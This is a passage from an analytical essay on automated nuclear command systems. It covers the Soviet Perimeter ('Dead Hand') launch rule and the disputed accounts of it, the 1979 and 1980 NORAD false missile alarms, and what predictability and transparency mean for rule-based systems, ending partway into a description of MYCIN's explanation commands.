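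If all these conditions held, Borrie writes, launch authority passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing many layers of the normal chain of command. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes three or four duty officers in an underground concrete globe outside Moscow.

An order from the bunker would then have gone to the command rockets. According to Blair, a buried low-frequency antenna could reach launch sites up to 600 miles away, where the rockets stood in silos or on mobile launchers. The rockets would record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it for about thirty minutes as they flew over the missile fields of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The nuclear missiles would launch without any action by their local crews. Korobushin said the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square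 centimetre, compared with more than 100 for the missiles they would command.

### The rule as a truth table

A machine can check three of these conditions as yes-or-no questions: whether it has received the activation message, whether the sensors indicate explosions, and whether the link to the General Staff is down. They can combine in eight ways.

| Activated? | Explosions reported? | Contact lost? | Result |
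|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Nothing happens |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing happens |
| No | Yes | No | Perimeter stays off; the leaders can respond through normal channels |
| No | Yes | Yes | Perimeter stays off, and nobody in Moscow can order a response |
| Yes | No | No | Perimeter waits |
| Yes | No | Yes | Perimeter waits |
| Yes | Yes | No | Perimeter waits; the leaders decide |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Authority passes to the bunker crew |

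Authority passes only if the system has been activated (A), explosions have been reported (E) and contact with the General Staff has been lost (L). In logical notation, the rule is A ∧ E ∧ L, where ∧ means "and". A communications failure during a crisis would therefore not transfer authority if the sensors reported no explosions, and neither would a false report of explosions while the General Staff could still be reached.

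The crew's decision adds a fourth condition, C. The command rockets launch only when A ∧ E ∧ L ∧ C is true, which is one combination out of sixteen. A fully automatic version would drop C. The two versions differ only when all three machine-checked conditions hold and the crew decides not to launch, and the long argument over whether Perimeter was automatic is about that case.

The fourth row of the table shows a gap in the system's protection. If an attack destroyed the leadership before anyone had activated Perimeter, the bunker crew would have had no authority to respond. The leaders did not have to decide on retaliation before the missiles arrived, but they still needed time to send one command, and a Pershing II might not have left them enough. They might therefore have sent it early, when they only suspected an attack.

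Topychkanov describes a different rule. People can put Perimeter on alert, but it can also go on alert by itself when data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack. It then sends a yes-or-no query to the General Staff, which forwards it to the supreme commander if he is alive and reachable. If no reply comes, Perimeter sends the query to the Cheget briefcase, and after that to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. It begins retaliation only if none of them responds.

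That rule would close the gap in the fourth row, because nobody would have to activate the system beforehand, but it would also leave people with less control. Topychkanov writes that Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, since authorised commanders can see every change in its status and cancel it at any stage. This is a weaker safeguard than "human in the loop" usually implies, because under that rule the launch goes ahead if everybody is silent, and people who have lost their communications cannot cancel anything.

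### Whether anyone built an automatic trigger

Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that the Soviet Union had a working system that would launch all its remaining missiles automatically, even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He called it Mertvaia Ruka, Russian for Dead Hand.

Nine months later Hines raised the subject with Surikov, who had spent more than thirty years building and testing missiles and related systems. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, then rejected it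 on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized".

Both men were in a position to know, but they cannot both be right about the trigger. Surikov seems the better witness on this point, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and documents partly support his account. Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which the leadership would activate in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated this way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch, but adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

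Korobushin may have been describing a real system but exaggerating one part of it. Engineers could have built the sensors, the bunker and the rockets without the connection that would turn sensor readings into a launch order automatically. The 1984 exercise is compatible with this. Hines and his colleagues think Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and work on transmission could have continued whatever he decided.

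Blair's 1993 article is closer to Korobushin's account. It describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the apparatus is totally automated. If the team's tasks were mechanical, its members could physically have refused to perform them but had no recognised right to do so.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, put more weight on the people in the system. He answered Blair in the same newspaper with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", and described the Soviet command procedures in a 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, he was also the main source for Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's account,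 says the system hands authority to a single man in a hidden bunker. Borrie also relies on Thompson but says authority passes to a small group of officers.

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners drew up plans to remove people from the system but decided it was too risky. However, he doubts that officers drilled to follow a checklist would have departed from it.

| Account | Was the launch automatic? | What could people do? | Are Dead Hand and Perimeter the same? |
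|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes, once activated | Activate it in a crisis | Uses only the name Dead Hand |
| Surikov, 1993 | Designed, then rejected | Not discussed | Uses Dead Hand for the automatic trigger |
| Blair, 1993 | Almost entirely | Activate it; carry out mechanical steps | Describes one system |
| Yarynich, through Thompson, 2009 | No | Decide in the bunker | Same system, two names |
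| Hoffman, 2009 | Considered, then dropped | Work through a checklist | No: Dead Hand was the automatic plan |
| Borrie, 2019 | Partly | Decide in the bunker | No: Perimeter is the rockets, which Dead Hand could use |
| Topychkanov, 2019 | It could be | Reply to queries or cancel | Yes, but avoids the name Dead Hand |
| Podvig, 2025 | Discussed, never in operation | Assess and decide, with unknown freedom | No: Perimeter is the rockets, Dead Hand an automatic arrangement |

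Some writers use Dead Hand to mean the automatic trigger, which never existed, and others use it for the whole system, which entered service in 1985. Their accounts can therefore disagree about whether Dead Hand existed and both be correct. Topychkanov avoids the name because, he says, Russian-language open sources have never supported it. Korobushin did use it in Russian, though in an interview and not in print.

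The table also draws on fewer independent witnesses than it appears to. Borrie takes much of his description from Thompson, whose main source was Yarynich. Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions the reserve post had to check, and Topychkanov cites Thompson's interview with Yarynich. When these writers agree, they may only be repeating what one well-informed officer said.

Several central points rest only on participants' testimony, including the choice of sensors, the contents of the "fail deadly" message, Akhromeev's motives and the claim that authority passed to a bunker crew. The interview records also have weaknesses. Hines's team preferred to question people separately so that they wouldn't influence one another, but Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview. The published texts for both Korobushin and Surikov are summaries written from notes. There is other evidence for the two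 launches in 1984 and for the leadership's lack of interest in an automatic mode.

### The argument that Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch early

Borrie reports that the Soviet Union thought Perimeter would add to stability. Leaders who received a warning of attack would not have to choose between launching on doubtful evidence and losing the chance to respond. They could activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the system would not launch. But a system that can launch thousands of warheads after its owners are dead also sounds dangerous. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped to God that the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

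Suppose a leader thinks it equally bad to launch on a false alarm and to fail to answer a real attack. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, and r the probability that retaliation would still follow a real attack if the leader waited. Launching at once is a mistake if the warning is false, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting is a mistake if the attack is real and retaliation fails, which has probability p(1 − r). Launching is therefore the smaller risk only when p is greater than 1/(2 − r).

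If r, the chance that retaliation survives an attack, is 20 per cent because an attack would probably stop Moscow from sending orders, the leader should launch once the warning seems more than about 56 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter raised r to 90 per cent, the leader should wait unless the warning seemed more than 91 per cent likely to be real. These values of r are invented, but whatever the values, the more confident leaders are that retaliation will survive, the stronger the evidence they should demand before launching.

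The argument then depends on whether Soviet leaders had that confidence, and Surikov said they did not. He said that well-informed military and civilian leaders doubted that the communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively, if at all, and that they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Perimeter could not have raised r by much if the missiles it commanded were unlikely to work.

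Podvig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that Perimeter helped to make an existing policy of waiting workable by protecting a way to send the order to retaliate, which the policy depended on. After sending the preliminary command, the General Staff would normally have waited for confirmation of the attack, typically nuclear detonations on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still have chosen not to respond. They had no need to hurry, because they thought a small surviving force would be enough. The assumption in one Soviet document was that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

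Korobushin recalled that the force was designed to launch quickly. Satellites would detect an attack about thirty minutes before impact, and radars would confirm it about fourteen minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to all the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. By these figures, leaders could have taken nearly thirteen minutes to decide after the radar confirmation and still launched before impact. He asked why else the country would have spent billions of roubles on such a system. His evidence does not refute the calming argument, since a government can pay for both a fast response and a delayed one. But it suggests that although Perimeter gave leaders the option of waiting, they could still plan to launch quickly and continued to do so.

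Blair said in an interview for PBS's *Russian Roulette* that Russia relied very heavily on launching its forces quickly and so had very little time to decide. He was talking about the years after 1995, when, according to Topychkanov, Russia froze Perimeter. His account would be strong evidence against the calming argument if the system had been running at the time, but the return of time pressure without it is roughly what Perimeter's defenders would expect.

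His stronger objection is that the system might launch by accident. In 1993 he wrote that nobody could know how likely this was, but that the risk clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. Leaders would activate Perimeter in such a crisis, and activation removes one of the three machine-checked barriers in the truth table. If they switched it on to reduce the risk of reacting to a false warning, they would have accepted the risk that false readings and a broken link might coincide while it was on. Which of these two risks was larger depends on the sensors' error rates and on the crew, and no figures for either are public.

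Perimeter could have calmed only Soviet leaders, since the United States did not know about it. No Soviet leader is known to have held back in a crisis because of it. The most dangerous Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, came before Perimeter entered service.

The United States relied on people for the same purpose. According to Blair, US commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. These conditions closely resemble Perimeter's, but a commander judged whether they were met. Borrie adds that the United States never developed its own rocket transmitters into an equivalent of Dead Hand, for fear of an accident.

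### After the Cold War

Accounts of what happened to Perimeter after 1991 are hard to reconcile. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it and kept it on combat alert at all times. Topychkanov says that Russia froze the system in 1995, when it was taking some of its nuclear forces off alert, but did not dismantle it. He adds that parts of the infrastructure became outdated. In 2009, however, Yarynich told Thompson that the system was continuously being upgraded. Thompson, in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, described it as still in place but on lower alert. Perhaps engineers kept improving the system while it was off duty, or the freeze was less complete than Topychkanov believes.

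In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was operational. Topychkanov notes that Russian officials have never explained why they revived it. In November 2018 Viktor Esin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the force, said that Perimeter was working and had been upgraded. He also doubted that it would remain effective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and put such missiles back in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

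Topychkanov shares the doubt, arguing that the warheads that survived a first strike would be too few for the mass retaliation Perimeter's designers had in mind. The Soviet Union had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when Perimeter entered service, while Russia in 2018 had about 6,850, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed. But by the standard of the Soviet document that Podvig cites, destroying 80 targets would have been enough, and an arsenal much smaller than the Soviet one could still do that.

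Russia's published nuclear doctrine has moved towards an earlier response. The 2020 version lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. A government that planned to fire on warning would have less use for Perimeter, which was designed for retaliation after the explosions. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain, and thinks the underlying procedures have probably changed little since Soviet times.

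Russian politicians have also used the system's reputation. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote on Telegram that President Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had responded to Medvedev's statements by ordering two nuclear submarines to move.

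## Predictability: what fixed rules guarantee and what they do not

NORAD's computers followed fixed rules, yet in November 1979 and June 1980 they displayed false warnings of large Soviet missile attacks to American officers. Whether these false alarms count as evidence that such systems were unpredictable depends on what "predictable" means.

### Defining predictability

A rule-based program combines each input, such as a radar report, with its internal state, meaning everything it has stored from earlier inputs. The rules then produce an output and a new state. In symbols:

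(y, s′) = f(x, s)

A rule-based program applies fixed rules to an input and its current state, then produces an output and a new state that it carries forward. The program is predictable to a particular person, over a particular range of inputs, to the extent that the person can work out the output before the program runs. An engineer who knows the rules and the current state may therefore predict an output that surprises the officer at the screen.

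Predictions of this kind are conditional. Someone who knows the refrigerator alarm's rule can say which readings will make it call the pharmacist. To say whether it will call tonight, they would also have to forecast the readings, including any false ones, and fixed rules do little to help with that. A government that wants to know whether its warning system will raise a false alarm next month would likewise have to forecast the readings the system will receive.

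Predictability also differs from reliability, correctness and safety. A reliable system keeps working as its designers intended, a correct one gives the right answer, and a safe one avoids serious harm. A clock that always runs ten minutes slow is predictable but incorrect. A pedestrian crossing that stopped traffic at random intervals would be unpredictable but could still be safe if cars always had a red light when pedestrians had a green one. A missile force that launched automatically at every radar alarm would be predictable but extremely dangerous.

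### The argument for predictability

The case for calling rule-based systems predictable rests on four premises:

1. Given the same input and internal state, the system always gives the same output.
2. People know the rules, and the machine carries them out correctly.
3. The inputs mean what the rules assume they mean.
4. People can list the possible inputs and test the system on them.

If all four are true, people can know in advance how the system will behave. Determinism and known rules are enough to predict what a screen will show for given data. Predicting what it will show during a Soviet attack, or when there is no attack, also requires the data to mean what the rules assume. Testing matters because nobody can be sure they have understood a long program just by reading it.

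Determinism is the easiest premise to defend, but it guarantees only that a system will do the same thing again given the same starting state and inputs. This is little use to an investigator who cannot reconstruct them. NORAD's missile warning computer system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. To repeat one of its outputs exactly, engineers might have had to restore what every relevant computer had in memory and reproduce the order in which messages had reached it.

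Fixed rules also guarantee consistent results only within a single program. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts did not process data identically. Each system could have been deterministic and still have given its officers a different picture of the same attack.

### 9 November 1979: exercise data on the live screens

In the autumn of 1979 NORAD was testing new software on the same 427M system that handled real warnings. NORAD staff had seen the risk and asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On 9 November a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display.

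The simulation showed 1,400 missiles on the screens, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bomber forces and land-based missiles. The test data went out for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as its designers intended.

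Defence secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a report to President Carter, which reached the White House with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) noticed inconsistencies because they also received some data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

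The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes to declare that there was no attack. The figures may measure different steps, since officers could agree that a warning was false before NORAD formally said so.

By then ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary on board. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable with instructions for briefing NATO allies, adds that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within minutes.

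Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that US bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces, and the State Department told the allies the same. Brown's report is the better evidence because he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of the event, although he had an interest in sounding reassuring.

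Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because a simulation was already running as part of a software test when it passed into the live display, and nobody could explain how. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

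Brown reported that staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved software testing to a new $16 million site in Colorado Springs, where a working equivalent of 427M ran outside the mountain. This closed off the route the data had taken, so the repair did not depend on knowing exactly what that route was.

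As far as the records show, the display rules worked properly, turning reports of missiles into symbols of missiles as they would have in a real attack. But the resulting display was reliable only if the reports described real missiles, and in this accident they did not. A simulated missile was useful for testing only because the computer handled it like a real one, so once the simulation reached the live system, nothing in the rules separated the two. Anyone who knew the rules and knew that test data was coming could have predicted the false alarm, but nobody in the command posts knew about the test data.

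### 3 and 6 June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The next failure began with a routine check on communications. NORAD continuously sent messages to SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, so that each could see its link was working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but normally had zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles.

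A small computer called a multiplexer prepared the messages. In the summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes the errors as random, both in which command post received them and which spaces they filled.

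The first sign came on 28 May. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense memo to Carter, reports that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody acted on the numbers, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June the false numbers lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater report that the first appeared at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The table combines their account with the Department of Defense memo and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

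| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| About 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines; the screen soon clears and the crews shut the engines down |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference; 220 ICBMs then appear, all marked as having already hit |
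| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later, the president's emergency aircraft near Washington also taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to stay on the ground. *The New York Times* reported that missile crews had also gone on higher alert, but this is not in the official accounts.

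Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing very different attacks. NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles, because its data came by another route. NORAD staff could therefore say with confidence that they saw no attack, but they could not see the data their equipment was sending to the other posts.

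Some of the alert continued even after officers had concluded there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off preparations to launch the Pacific aircraft, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack and stayed in the air for several hours.

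The cause was still unknown when Brzezinski (1980) answered Carter's questions soon afterwards in *Missile Warning Incident*. NORAD had installed a software trap, code meant to recognise the false numbers and stop them. It also set the computers up as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the error.

On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the trap did not catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and a few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Two minutes after the first display the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference, and NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO's listing of a Threat Assessment Conference for that day is probably a mistake, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of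 a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, describes a response that stayed below that level.

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Besides the validity check and the monitoring of outgoing messages, engineers made two changes aimed at the way the false numbers had spread:

- The link check became an ordinary communications test with no spaces for missile numbers. A corrupted test message could no longer look like an attack, and any message that did contain missile numbers set off an alert at NORAD.
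- SAC's duty officer had previously had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The new orders were to compare NORAD's report with data direct from the sensors first, under most conditions.

The validity check used a cyclic redundancy check, which attaches to each message a number calculated from its contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. In a simpler version, the sender adds up the digits of a message full of zeros and attaches the total, 0. If a fault then changes one digit to 2, the receiver's total is 2, which does not match. The check can detect only faults that occur after the sender calculates the number, because a number calculated from an already corrupted message would match it.

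The June failures contradicted the premise that the machine carries out its rules correctly. The rule was to send zeros when there were no missiles, and the equipment sent something else. A deterministic program still runs on physical parts, which wear out. Computers commonly store the digit 0 as the bits 0000 and the digit 2 as 0010, so one faulty bit could turn a 0 into a 2. One faulty bit could not produce the counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or 6 on 6 June, and the official explanation that the chip wrote twos does not account for either count.

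### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in 1996 that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

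In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, as did IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), an early version of Kimball's essay. In March 2020 Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980, citing newly declassified documents, but still blamed the simulation software from the November accident. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* gives a third date, 19 November 1979, from a 2013 interview with Brzezinski.

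The June date seems most likely because that alarm began before half past two in the morning, Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night, and 2,200 looks like the output of a chip that wrote twos. Memories of several alarms may also have merged. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo about the false radar report of 3 October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him on a conference call at four that morning, which he called "a very chilling experience".

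### How many cases engineers would have to test

Simple arithmetic shows that the premise about testing is false for any large system, though neither accident does. The three conditions that a machine could check in Perimeter gave a truth table of eight rows. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so n conditions give 2ⁿ cases, and forty conditions give about 1.1 trillion.

At a million tests a second, a computer could test all 2⁴⁰ combinations of forty yes-or-no conditions in about thirteen days. But a program with internal state may also respond to the order of events. If the conditions can change between moments, testing every combination across just two moments would require 2⁸⁰ tests, which would take the same computer about 38 billion years. Real inputs create even more cases, because a radar reports speeds and positions as well as yes-or-no values.

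Engineers do not need to try every case if they can show that some conditions have no effect on others. Forty conditions that fall into ten separate groups of four need only 10 × 16 = 160 tests. Sometimes they can skip testing and reason from the rule. Perimeter's rule required activation, so as long as the equipment followed the rule, no combination of the other conditions could pass authority to the bunker without activation.

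Both shortcuts work only if the parts are as separate in practice as they are in the design. In NORAD's design, the number of missiles in a message depended only on what the warning computers had reported. The faulty chip made it also depend on whether one circuit was working. A test of the rules alone would have missed this fault because it was in the hardware. To find it, someone would have had to think of corrupting the link-check message and seeing how SAC responded.

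Testing the live system was also dangerous. The alarm of 9 November came out of a software test, and the one on 6 June came while NORAD was trying to reproduce a fault. The separate test site allowed dangerous inputs to be tried without alarming anyone, but its equipment was a copy that did not share the live system's worn parts.

### How often the system raised false warnings

Official counts of false alarms from the period differ widely, mainly because they cover different events. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven false alarms since the first missile-warning radars came into service in 1960, the latest in December 1976. In every case NORAD's commander had reported no confidence that the attack was real. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at which officers discussed possible launches, and got much larger numbers.

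| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

Many of the routine conferences dealt with real events that threatened nobody, and others with changes to the sensors that might have produced odd readings. The 147 conferences on possible threats are a better measure of how often officers had to rule out an attack. Officers held one of these about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in the first half of 1980.

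Two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences followed the computer failures of 9 November and 3 June. The Oregon radar's false report of 3 October 1979 led to another. The remaining one followed a Soviet submarine exercise on 15 March 1980, in which four missiles were launched from near the Kuril Islands and the possible paths of one seemed to reach the United States.

None of these counts covers computer faults properly. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Brzezinski's list of seven alarms may therefore omit some computer faults, which are the failures that matter most for judging predictability.

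The sensor alarms were frequent partly because designers chose to keep the system sensitive. The satellites compared each source of heat with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and other things in the atmosphere or on the ground could look similar. A stricter rule would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed a launch. Designers could therefore expect many false alarms, but could not predict when the next would come or what would cause it.

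### Predictable parts in an unpredictable whole

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. Their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The parts are also tightly coupled, which means one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. Small failures can then combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

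Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, but officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. He also thought the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers might have been quicker to launch bombers.

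The events of 3 June fit the theory well. Each rule involved was simple and had a sensible purpose:

- NORAD sent constant test messages in the attack format so that everyone would know the links were working.
- SAC alerted its crews at any indication of attack because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape.
- Pacific Command prepared its aircraft for launch when a Threat Assessment Conference met, so that a command post would survive an attack.

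Together these rules meant that a worn-out chip in Colorado could start bomber engines across the United States and put an aircraft in the air over the Pacific. An engineer who knew all the rules and had thought of that fault could have predicted this result. But the rules belonged to different commands, and few would have suspected the link-check message, which was a safety feature.

Tight coupling is harder to find. The American system looks tightly coupled up to the point where bombers are alerted, and much looser after that. SAC's crews were starting their engines within two minutes, but nothing irreversible followed, and officers did not call the conference that would have brought in the president on either occasion. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. After the 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that the system corrected its errors before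 they could build up dangerously. Seven months later he wrote that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people and procedures around them.

The American and Soviet warning systems may have been more tightly coupled to each other than the parts within either system were. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert in their warning data and raise their own forces' readiness, which American sensors would then detect. A defence official would not rule it out, saying only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Neither side knew enough about the other's rules to predict how the two systems would behave together, even if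 it could have predicted its own perfectly.

A defender of rule-based systems can reply that engineers were able to trace and correct both faults because the machines were deterministic. The reply is strongest for June 1980. Because the rules were fixed, investigators knew that a working system would have sent a string of zeros, so any other number was evidence of a fault. The false numbers had reached other command posts but not NORAD's own screen, which pointed to the equipment that prepared outgoing messages. All three incidents had occurred with the computers in the same configuration, and the error came back when NORAD restored that configuration.

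The reply is weaker for November 1979, since nobody managed to reproduce that failure. Even the June diagnosis was incomplete, because Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again under test. A contractor's analysis nevertheless concluded that the chip was to blame, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. An intermittent fault may behave this way, but people who call a machine deterministic don't usually have such behavior in mind.

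Tracing a fault is easier than predicting it. The engineers began with a false alarm and worked backwards. To predict it, they would have had to pick out that chip and that message format from everything else that might go wrong. GAO judged that better procedures and checks on outgoing messages would have prevented the November and June failures. It was less hopeful about false launch reports from the sensors, since no system could cover every exception. The repairs removed the known causes of false alarms, but Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert", and in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

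## Transparency: who could read the rules

When SAC's screen showed 200 missiles on 3 June 1980, the officers watching it could not see where the number had come from. NORAD's engineers could study the circuits and the message format, and they eventually traced the number to a faulty chip. The system was much more transparent to the engineers than to the officers, so calling it transparent means little without specifying to whom.

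Four groups had reason to understand the rules in a nuclear command system, and they needed to find out different things.

| Audience | What they need to find out | When they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which rule or part produced an output, and how to change it | Before the system enters service, and after a fault |
| Operators | What evidence lies behind an alarm | Within minutes |
| Leaders | What the system will do if they activate it, and how far to trust its warnings | Before a crisis, since a crisis leaves little time to learn |
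| Adversaries | Whether retaliation will follow an attack | Before they decide whether to attack |

The claim that rule-based systems are transparent is most convincing when applied to their developers. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) write that developers can scrutinise written rules more fully than the behaviour of many machine-learning systems. They also point out that developers of a system with many lines of code have many chances to make a mistake or miss an implication.

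### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Operators cannot read through a program while an alarm is sounding, so they need to see the few rules and facts that produced the output in front of them. Researchers at Stanford University worked on this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and how to treat it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands, WHY and HOW, that a doctor could type during a consultation.

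In the example, the doctor has answered fourteen questions about a patient. The fifteenth is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays the rule it is using, Rule 037, and lists the conditions already met separately from the one still open. The bacteria are already known to be gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule's conclusion is that the bacteria belong to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8, where 1 would be definite.

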